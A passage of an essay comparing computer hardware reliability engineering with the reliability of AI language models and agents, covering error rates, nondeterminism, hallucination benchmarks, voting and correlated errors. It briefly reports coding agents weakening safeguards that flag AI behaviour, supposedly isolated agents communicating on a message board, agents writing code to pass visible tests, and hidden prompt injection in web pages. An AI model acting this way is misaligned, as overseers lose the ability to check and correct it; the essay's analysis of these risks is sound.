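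The most prominent critic of the method was Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming and the first author of the taxonomy of faults and errors cited earlier. He argued that the students had followed a casual process and that a more rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs failed less often than any whose failure rates the critics had published. They also noted that the critics had counted only identical faults, whereas programs that fail on the same input undermine voting even if their faults are different. The strongest support for their result came from a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. It tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

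The objections that the programmers were students rather than professionals and that their programs were small, with between 327 and 1,004 lines, are harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They said N-version programming might still be worthwhile, but would probably be less reliable than the theory predicted.

In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from five vendors (The Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). The agents wrote 69 programs from the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three languages, and 21 programs failed the acceptance test.

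| Programs | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 |
| AI agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| AI agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| AI agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The AI-written programs seem to have failed less often than the students' programs, though later human programmers also did better than the students. Yet the AI-written programs failed together 7 to 71 times as often as predicted. The counts were nearly equal in three languages, which suggests that the shared mistakes came from the problem or the agents' approach to it, and that the choice of language made little difference.

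These experiments can refute independence, but Butler and Finelli explain why no practical experiment could confirm it at the levels of reliability that aircraft need. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times more often than independence would predict. A team that tested the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and might conclude that the versions were independent.

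### Proof, and what it assumes

Formal verification avoids the need for so many tests by proving that a program does what its specification requires. Take a function that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers, *a* and *b*. There are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, so a computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years. A proof needs only two cases. If *a* is greater than *b*, the function correctly returns *a*. Otherwise *b* is at least as large as *a*, and the function correctly returns *b*. The proof covers every input, including those no tester would think of.

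The best-known large example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C code follow its specification. They built a mathematical model of what each C statement does to the state of the machine, then proved that every step the code can take corresponds to a step the specification allows.

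Such a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. The specification must describe what the users want, since a program can correctly implement a bad design. The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler, a small amount of low-level code and the hardware worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the machine code for some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

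In the notation of the first section, the proof shows that if the kernel starts in a good state, every state that *f* produces is also good. It does not cover states produced by bit flips. For example, the kernel keeps tables of which program may use which part of memory. The proof rules out any sequence of requests that would let one program read another's data without permission, but a flipped bit in a table could grant that access even though the kernel's code runs correctly.

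An attacker can deliberately cause bit flips with a Rowhammer attack, which can use only reads that the kernel properly allows. A proof that a program is correct can therefore be valid while the computer running it is open to attack. Designers can extend the proof's model of the computer to include some hardware faults and prove that the software tolerates them. For example, a program can store three copies of a value so that it can tolerate an error in one. The proof then depends on the assumption that no fault corrupts two copies at once.

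A proof that a program is correct does not give its failure rate on a real machine, which still depends on the hardware and its checks. ECC helps seL4 by preserving instructions that have been proved correct, but it does not help a faulty calendar program, because the instructions it preserves are already wrong.

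## The argument that AI can be trusted as computers are

People trust banks' computers and fly in aircraft that computers control, although hardware errs and nobody can test the software for a billion hours. That suggests an argument about AI components, which are trained models, such as language models, used as parts of larger systems. It has four premises:

1. Every computer has an error rate above zero.
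2. People reasonably trust computers.
3. Their trust rests on a low rate of harmful errors, not on perfect determinism.
4. Engineers can also measure and reduce the error rate of an AI component.

If all four hold, AI components can earn the same trust as computers.

The fault logs from Google, Jaguar and ByteDance show that the first premise is true. The second is true of some machines in some uses. Most people browse the web on a computer without ECC, but regulators would not accept unprotected memory in a flight-control system. People also withdraw trust when the evidence changes, as Airbus did when it told airlines to remove L104 before the next flight.

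The third premise is right that users care whether the answer is correct. But it leaves out how engineers lowered the error rate. Much of their method, from check bits to ByteDance's replays, is to compute something twice and compare the results exactly, which works only if healthy hardware gives the same result every time.

The engineering blog post *When the Hardware Lies* (tianpan.co) directly compares faulty chips with language models. It calls determinism the "immune system" that protected software from bad hardware, and argues that language models are the first major workload without it. If a healthy machine can give different answers to the same question, a mismatch no longer points to a defective chip. The damage is also hard to recognise. In the fault-injection studies the post draws on, only about 1 per cent of silent corruptions produced invalid numbers. The rest looked plausible,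 so a user might notice only a slightly worse answer.

Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab rejects the related excuse that a little more variation does no harm because AI systems are "already probabilistic". In September 2025 the company found the cause of much of this variation and removed it.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score *z* for every token it knows and converts the scores into probabilities:

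*p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

The program then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which engineers call sampling. The number *T*, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours the leading token. With three candidates, it works like this:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 (the limit) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

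Sampling is deliberate, and a program can switch it off by setting the temperature to 0, but answers to the same question can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which the company gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

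The calculation that generates a reply normally has no operations that depend on the order in which GPU threads finish their additions, although variation in that order is the usual explanation for differing replies. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. The variation did matter in training, where ByteDance had to fix it.

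The main cause turned out to be batching. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, to keep the GPU busy. The size of the batch changes how the program divides long additions among the GPU's cores, and the division changes the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4:

```
in one piece      ((1,000 + 4) + 4) + 4      1,000
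in two pieces     (1,000 + 4) + (4 + 4)      1,010
```

In the first line, each 4 disappears when the sum rounds back to 1,000. In the second, two 4s add up to 8 first, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they can still reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are nearly tied. Every later token then depends on different preceding text, so the answers diverge.

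The server is still deterministic, so s₁ = f(s₀) holds in the notation of the first section. But the starting state s₀ includes everyone else's requests, which no single user can see or control, so the server's answers vary from the user's point of view.

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by splitting each sum the same way whatever the batch size. A sum over 1,000 items, for example, always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With that change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model, though the company had not yet put much work into making it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work and describes a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

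According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the number and version of the GPUs also change a model's responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. A rounding difference in an early step can change the reasoning that follows and affect the model's accuracy.

### Repeatable answers can be wrong

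Variation and error are separate, so removing one need not reduce the other. The two versions of Feynman's birthplace are both correct, because he was born in Queens, which is part of New York City. But every copy of the calendar program that treats 2100 as a leap year gives the same wrong date every time.

A model might answer two questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and give the right answer a probability of 60 per cent on the first and 40 per cent on the second. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it will be right half the time on average. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable answer, so it gets the first question right and the second wrong every time, which is again half. A user who asks the second question twice gets the same wrong answer both times and may take the agreement as confirmation. On real questions the two methods can differ in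 average accuracy, but determinism by itself does not make answers more accurate.

The guarantee also covers only identical inputs. A question with one word changed is a new input, and a repeatable model may answer it differently. Users who want consistency usually want similar questions to get similar answers, and fixing the order of additions does not ensure that.

Repeatability lets programmers tell whether a change in their own code altered a result. It also lets an operator send the same request to two GPUs of the same type and suspect a defect if even one bit differs. The defence described as lost on tianpan.co can therefore be recovered, though processing is slower.

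Repeatability also helps with training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and learns from a score for each answer. One program generates the answers and another updates the model, and small numerical differences between the two can disrupt training. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the scores collapsed partway through training unless the two programs matched bit for bit or a statistical correction allowed for the mismatch.

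All these gains are in the reliability of the hardware that runs the model. If the model has learned something false, two healthy GPUs will produce exactly the same false answer.

### What memory can compare with

Premise 4 also has to cover those mistakes, which are harder to compare with the memory errors that ECC corrects. Check bits are computed from a value that already exists, but a language model's answer, like the product of a multiplication, is usually new, so there is no stored value to check it against.

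Readers also can't see factual errors from the answer alone. An error-correcting code keeps its valid codewords far enough apart that a small error produces an invalid one. Written language has some of this redundancy, so readers notice most misspellings, but the facts in a sentence have very little. "Feynman was born in 1918" and "Feynman was born in 1919" differ by one character, and both are good English, so the wrong sentence looks as valid as the right one, as did the 4 that had been a 5.

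Answers in mathematics and programming are easier to check. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can verify step by step. One day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) takes these details from OpenAI's revision history. A wrong sign changes one symbol, and a proof-checking program rejects a step that does not follow. But few requests to a language model come with a checker. An operator can use other models as checkers, though models tend to make the same mistakes, as the AI-written versions of the anti-missile program did.

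Faulty memory also cannot interfere with the controller's ECC decoder, whereas an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running programs and editing files, may be able to change the checks on its own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an OpenAI incident report of 20 October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An engineer can prevent this by keeping the checks where the agent cannot write, but has to add that separation, which is already built into ECC memory.

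### A rate that moves with the work

The first half of premise 4 is that engineers can measure an AI component's error rate. They often do, but a single model has many error rates.

The different kinds of memory fault occur in roughly the same proportions from one machine to the next. An engineer who knows the chip and its location can predict the total fault rate to within a small factor, almost regardless of the programs the machine runs.

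For a language model, the work itself largely determines the rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, contains estimates of how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help:

| Task | Period | Completed unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | March | 23% |
| Two to four hours of human work | October | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | March | 13% |
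| Four to eight hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

If nine tenths of an agent's tasks were monitoring and one tenth were code of this kind, it would succeed at 74 per cent of them overall, but with the proportions reversed it would succeed at only 30 per cent. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore look like a change in the agent's reliability. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own trend, because researchers may have changed what they delegate between March and October. The rise probably reflects better agents, but the figures are not enough to determine how much of it does.

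The figures also do not fit a constant failure rate per hour, which FIT assumes. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. If three and six hours are typical of the two groups, October's 46 per cent for the shorter tasks would become 21 per cent for the longer ones, but OpenAI estimated 35 per cent. For March, the formula gives 5 per cent, but the estimate was 13 per cent. This is probably because agents almost always complete some tasks and almost never complete others, whatever the length. Researchers may also choose long tasks with more care.

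An operator therefore has to know which tasks are hard for a model, and human intuition is a poor guide to this. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI, coined the phrase "jagged frontier" for the irregular boundary between what models do well and where they suddenly fail. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* (2026) cites an example from Stanford's 2026 *AI Index*, in which models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still could not reliably tell the time. Those models date from around the start of 2026, and newer ones may have overcome the problem. The unevenness persists in OpenAI's November figures, with a gap of 54 percentage points between two kinds of work in the same company.

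Public AI models may be getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Some measurements also depend on the models being measured, whereas a memory tester would not accept a chip's own estimate of its bit errors. For example, The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic's index of how much of its research and development Claude leads relies partly on ratings that Claude generates.

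Inputs may also come from somebody trying to make the model fail, as a Rowhammer attacker does with memory. But a Rowhammer attack needs thousands of row openings on a vulnerable chip, and PRAC can count them. An attacker can provoke an error in a language model just by writing text, perhaps hidden in a web page that the model will read, and can keep changing the wording until it works. A model's error rate on ordinary questions gives little indication of how often it will fail under such an attack.

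### Wrong answers and declined answers

SECDED flags a double error instead of delivering a wrong number, and the equivalent for a language model is to reply that it does not know.

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this. Its benchmark asks factual questions in fields such as business, health, law and software, and counts declined answers separately from wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

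wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declined answers)

The rate is the share of questions on which the model gives a wrong answer, out of those it fails to answer correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI), maximum effort | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B, a very small model | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), high effort | 4% |
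| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), medium effort | 4% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy. One can work out Fable's own rate from its other scores. It answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable got 12 per cent wrong:

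```
correct                          79
wrong               79 − 67      12
not correct        100 − 79      21
hallucination rate    12 / 21    57%
```

Because the published scores are rounded, the result could be anywhere between about 51 and 63 per cent. Like GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model on the list therefore guessed wrongly on more than half of the questions it could not answer.

A low rate does not show that a model knows much. The small model's 8 per cent means that when it fails to answer correctly, it seldom gives a wrong answer, and it could score that well while failing on most questions. But Gemini 4 Carbon was among the strongest models of the season, about two points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the company's overall index at its highest setting. So a capable model can decline when it does not know the answer, and how often it does so seems to depend on how its developer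 trained it. The designer faces a choice like the one Hamming described, between repairing more errors and catching more. Suppose a cautious model knew the answers to only 60 per cent of the questions and had a rate of 4 per cent. It would give 16 wrong answers per thousand questions, against Fable's 120, but would leave nearly 400 without a full answer.

Hardware does not report its errors as reliably as the comparison with a double error suggests. Given three wrong bits, Hsiao's code miscorrects 56 per cent of the time, almost the same share as GPT-6.2 Astra's and Fable's wrong guesses. Most of the GPU incidents at ByteDance would also have passed unnoticed without AEGIS. Users can tolerate such errors because they are rare. The example server would run for years between faults that defeat SECDED, while Fable missed 21 questions in every hundred. Fable should do better in everyday use,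 since the benchmark questions are deliberately hard, but even after a large correction for this it would still fail much more often than the server.

### How far apart the rates are

A direct comparison needs a common unit. ByteDance's GPUs had about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours, while AI companies count failures per hundred tasks. Suppose that an agent's task takes ten GPU-hours:

```
GPU incidents per task      510 × 10 / 10⁹      0.0000051, about 1 in 196,000
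agent failures per task     100% − 46%          0.54, about 1 in 2
ratio                       0.54 / 0.0000051    about 100,000
```

The ten hours are a guess. A GPU incident is also an error that may do no harm, whereas an agent's failure means that the task was left unfinished or needed a person. Many agent failures are obvious, and the researcher loses only time. A calculation more generous to agents counts only one agent failure in a hundred, the one that nobody notices, and treats every GPU incident as harmful. The agent still fails about 1,000 times as often as the hardware under it. In OpenAI's best category, monitoring training runs, agents fail 21 per cent of the time. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) presents this as a triumph in its headline. It is one for agents, but an engineer would reject a chip that failed that often.

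The gap matters less when the alternative is considered. A GPU multiplies numbers by a fixed rule, but the agent attempts work for which no conventional program exists, so the alternative to its 46 per cent is a human researcher's time, not a reliable computer. This is a good reason to use agents, but it does not show that they have earned the trust people give to hardware, which depends on the error rate whether or not a substitute exists.

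### Replies on behalf of the argument

Hardware engineers also started with wrong ideas about what caused bit flips and whether flips were independent, and they corrected those ideas with field data. On this view, today's uneven figures for AI agents are like the early error logs, and people will come to understand AI errors as engineers came to understand bit flips.

The evidence doesn't rule that out, but memory engineers had two advantages. One was that physical boundaries confine faults, so chipkill can repair any fault within a single chip, including kinds that nobody has seen. No one has found a comparable boundary that confines a language model's mistakes.

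The other advantage was that Siddiqua and colleagues could watch the same memory for five years. AI companies replace their models within months, and a new version can be worse at something. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on its index of coding agents. Most of the drop came from one test, where the newer model more often omitted key facts from its answers and lost 14 points. An operator who had measured the older model on such questions would have had the wrong figure after the upgrade. Airbus had a similar experience with L104, which was better than its predecessor in the ways its designers intended but worse in another.

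Repeating the measurement is quick for a model, though, which partly makes up for the shorter life. In Thinking Machines Lab's speed test, a single GPU running a small model produced 1,000 short answers in 26 seconds. At that speed, 100,000 test questions would take about 43 minutes. Finding the correct answers takes longer, but an operator can reuse them for the next version as long as they have not leaked into its training data.

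The other reply is to narrow the claim to particular models in particular uses, as Premise 2 did for machines. Suppose a company wants a model to sort incoming letters by department. Staff label 10,000 past letters, and the model gets 50 of them wrong. Its error rate is about 0.5 per cent, with a range of roughly 0.36 to 0.64 per cent from statistical uncertainty alone. If a misdirected letter causes only a day's delay, the company can reasonably rely on the model, and it has better evidence for doing so than most people have for relying on their laptops.

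The figure holds as long as the letters and the model stay the same. The company can check it by having someone grade 100 letters a week, which would serve as its version of an ECC log. Five or more errors in a week would be a clear warning, since at an error rate of 0.5 per cent that would happen by chance only about once in 5,800 weeks. A rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent would take several weeks to stand out. This test cannot show that the model is reliable enough for uses that demand extremely low error rates, because by the 3/*n* rule even 10,000 letters without a mistake would only rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000.

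The company can also instruct the model to pass doubtful letters to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the model identifies these letters. Suppose that it cannot direct 200 of the 10,000 letters correctly. A model that guessed wrongly on 59 per cent of those would misdirect 118 letters, while one with a rate of 4 per cent would misdirect eight and pass nearly all the others to a person. The benchmark rates may not apply to letters, so the company would also have to measure the rate on its own letters.

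## Voting and checking applied to AI models

Sorting a letter takes one decision, but an AI agent that repairs a program may take hundreds of steps, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If each step fails with probability *e*, independently of the others, and no later step repairs the damage, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ:

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
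|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because an agent may notice and undo a mistake, and some mistakes do no harm, like a bit flip in data that a program has finished with. OpenAI's estimates also fell more slowly with task length than a constant error rate predicts. Still, a model that errs once in a hundred steps needs correction before it can handle long tasks. Hardware engineers either compute a result several times and vote, or check it with a different method, and researchers have now tried both approaches on language models.

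### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, describe a system that used a language model (LLM) to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake. They argue that language models need an equivalent of the error correction that hides bit flips in computers.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the leading models of 2025 could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

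Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to the model for every move. Each call received the positions of all the disks, the previous move and a fixed procedure:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.

The model replied with the next move and the resulting positions, which became the input for the next call. No call had to process a record of the thousands of moves before it.

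The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, a required lead of *k* votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, the small model they chose, got about 22 steps in 10,000 wrong. Over the whole puzzle, the formula gives:

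```
required lead     wrong moves expected     chance of no error
1 (no voting)     2,307                    practically 0
2                 5.1                      0.6%
3                 0.011                    98.9%
```

Each vote added to the required lead divides the error rate by about 450, so a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of only four votes.

Voting can make a cheap model better value than a stronger one, but only if the cheap model is already right most of the time. Meyerson and colleagues projected the cost of a 95 per cent chance of success for several models:

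| Model | Errors per step | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 36% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 12 | $71,200 |

GPT-4.1 nano costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-4.1 mini but would have cost twelve times as much in total because it needs so many more votes. The team did not use gpt-oss-20B, the cheapest option, because its hosting service was less dependable.

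The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting because each step is short, the prompt contains a procedure that works, and every position has exactly one correct next move. The system can therefore count votes by checking whether answers match exactly, which would not work for a task such as summarising a contract, where two good answers would almost never match. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program of a few lines also solves the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models could carry out a known plan over a long chain of steps, and mostly left finding the plan for later work. In a small further experiment, models also divided the problem themselves, and voting raised the success rate for multiplying two six-digit numbers to 95 per cent.

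The vote almost failed at step 10,241 of the puzzle, where the system needed 18 votes to decide between three candidate answers. The right answer could lead by exactly three at that point only if at least eight of the votes were wrong, although the average error rate was about two in a thousand. In the published examples, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg. Two groups of wrong votes had the same illegal move but different resulting positions, so the system counted them as separate candidates, which split the wrong vote.

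Meyerson and colleagues had checked beforehand whether errors recur by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and no step went wrong both times. But each run had only about 22 errors, so the test could rule out only a repeat rate above roughly one in eight, while independent errors would repeat about once in 450 cases. They also discarded any answer that was very long or badly formatted, because such answers were wrong far more often. This helped mainly by removing some of the errors that several votes shared.

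### How alike the models' mistakes are

If one model keeps making the same mistake on a step, a vote among different models can correct it, but only if they go wrong on different questions. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when different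 companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on most questions by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

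A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Wrong answer keys could produce some of this overlap, since good models would then all be "wrong" in the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this with 15 small models that estimated quantities. An audit flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having a wrong key, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent. Repeated attempts by one model scattered almost independently around its usual answer, so averaging them removed the scatter. But the models' usual answers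 tended to be off in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65, and averaging more attempts cannot remove that error.

A panel of recent models shows what this does to a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of them, and the best single model on 71.8. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

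*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine voters and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.18 votes, and adding more models at that correlation could not raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings, but that does not explain why the models favoured the same ones.

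Voting can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the others often outvoted it, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

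The evidence on whether mixing models helps is divided. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal state. The correlation between errors was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs, at 8.9 per cent against 9.8, and with another kind of classifier it was higher, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4. A model from another family may make more errors, even if they are less similar to its partner's.

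*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten of its benchmarks, though the gains were small. On one set of difficult exam questions, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per hundred. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by 12 models for 224 problems. Voting among three versions from different models achieved 43 per cent of the improvement predicted by the usual formula, which assumes independent failures. When one model wrote all three versions, voting achieved less than 30 per cent.

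### Three models that share some errors

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the voting formula for redundant computers predicts that the majority will get 28 wrong.

Now suppose that 40 questions mislead all three models, and that each model's other 60 errors fall at random among the remaining 960 questions. On those, each model errs with probability 60/960 = 0.0625, so the majority's total is

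```
shared errors                                      40
other errors    960 × (3 × 0.0625² − 2 × 0.0625³)   11
majority wrong                                     51
```

The two cases compare as follows:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | 40 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of three wrong | 28 | 51 |
| Majority of nine wrong | 1 | 40 |
| All three agree | 730 | 831 |
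| All three agree and are wrong | 1 | 40 |

Voting still halves the errors, but adding more models cannot remove the 40 shared ones, which act like a common-cause failure in redundant computers. Gorbett and colleagues use a formula in which two models that each err with probability *p* are both wrong with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). That probability is 0.04375 in the example, so the correlation *ρ* is 0.375, which is not extreme, since Kohli measured 0.39.

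The last two rows matter most to an operator who relies on agreement. A unanimous answer is wrong once in 730 cases if errors are independent, but about once in 21 if they are shared. An operator who sends only the disagreements to a person will miss 40 of the 51 mistakes that the majority makes. The error rate was higher still in Kohli's data, where 9 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

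Copies of a model that run separately may still not vote independently. In August 2026, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had been communicating on a message board.

### Checks that do not share the weakness

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. With a reliable test of finished answers, the model has to produce a right answer only once. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, 100 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.4 per cent of the time, and a program that recognises every correct solution will find it. Voting on the same 100 attempts would probably choose a common wrong answer.

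The simplest tests recompute something. Suppose a model copies an invoice into a company's accounts, with three items at 120, 75 and 60 and a printed total of 255. If the model misreads the 75 as 15, an ordinary program adds the items, gets 195 instead of 255 and flags the invoice. Like the checksum for matrix multiplication, this test misses two errors that cancel out. It also accepts a correctly copied invoice that the company has already paid.

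A program's tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right ones. They are seldom complete, so some wrong programs pass. Suppose that 1 per cent do, and that a system keeps asking models for new programs until one passes:

```
                              right 50% of the time     right 5% of the time
programs written              10,000                    10,000
right, and pass               5,000                     500
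wrong, but pass               50                        95
wrong among those that pass   1%                        16%
```

The tests are equally strict in both columns, but they protect the user much less when the model is weak, because it writes many more wrong programs that could pass. The calculation also assumes that the model does not write code specifically to pass the tests. An agent that can read the tests may do that, so they are more useful if some are hidden from it.

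Mathematics has the strictest checker. A mathematician writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. The computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Scott Aaronson reported that both results came with proofs in Lean.

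People can rely on such a proof without knowing how often these models make mistakes or how many false starts there were. The check is also deterministic, so anyone can repeat it on another computer, and a bit flip that made one machine accept a bad step would be very unlikely to recur on the next.

However, a checker does not test whether the problem was stated correctly. Suppose a bank wants proof that no account balance can fall below zero, and the person who writes the statement represents balances as natural numbers, which start at zero. Lean's subtraction for natural numbers also stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The theorem is then true and easy to prove, and Lean will accept the proof, but it does not show that a real account cannot fall below zero when a customer with 3 pounds spends 5.

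The seL4 proof depends on its specification in the same way. For the exponential time result, people had to confirm that the formal definitions of running time and the logic problem match what theorists mean by them. That is far less work than checking the whole proof, and many experts will look at a famous problem. But a company that asks a model to write both its specification and its program may have nobody who reads either closely.

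### Models as judges

Few tasks have a checker of this kind. No program can test whether an essay is persuasive or a research plan is worth funding, so developers often ask another model to judge, and that model may have the same weaknesses as the first.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 other models' answers to exam questions. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after an adjustment for those models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of the questions and a larger Llama model on 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

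Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in their collections of wrong answers and explained how it arises. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one, so it overrates weaker models. It also marks right answers as wrong when it doesn't know them, so it underrates models better than itself. The second error is more serious if people hope to use today's models to supervise stronger ones.

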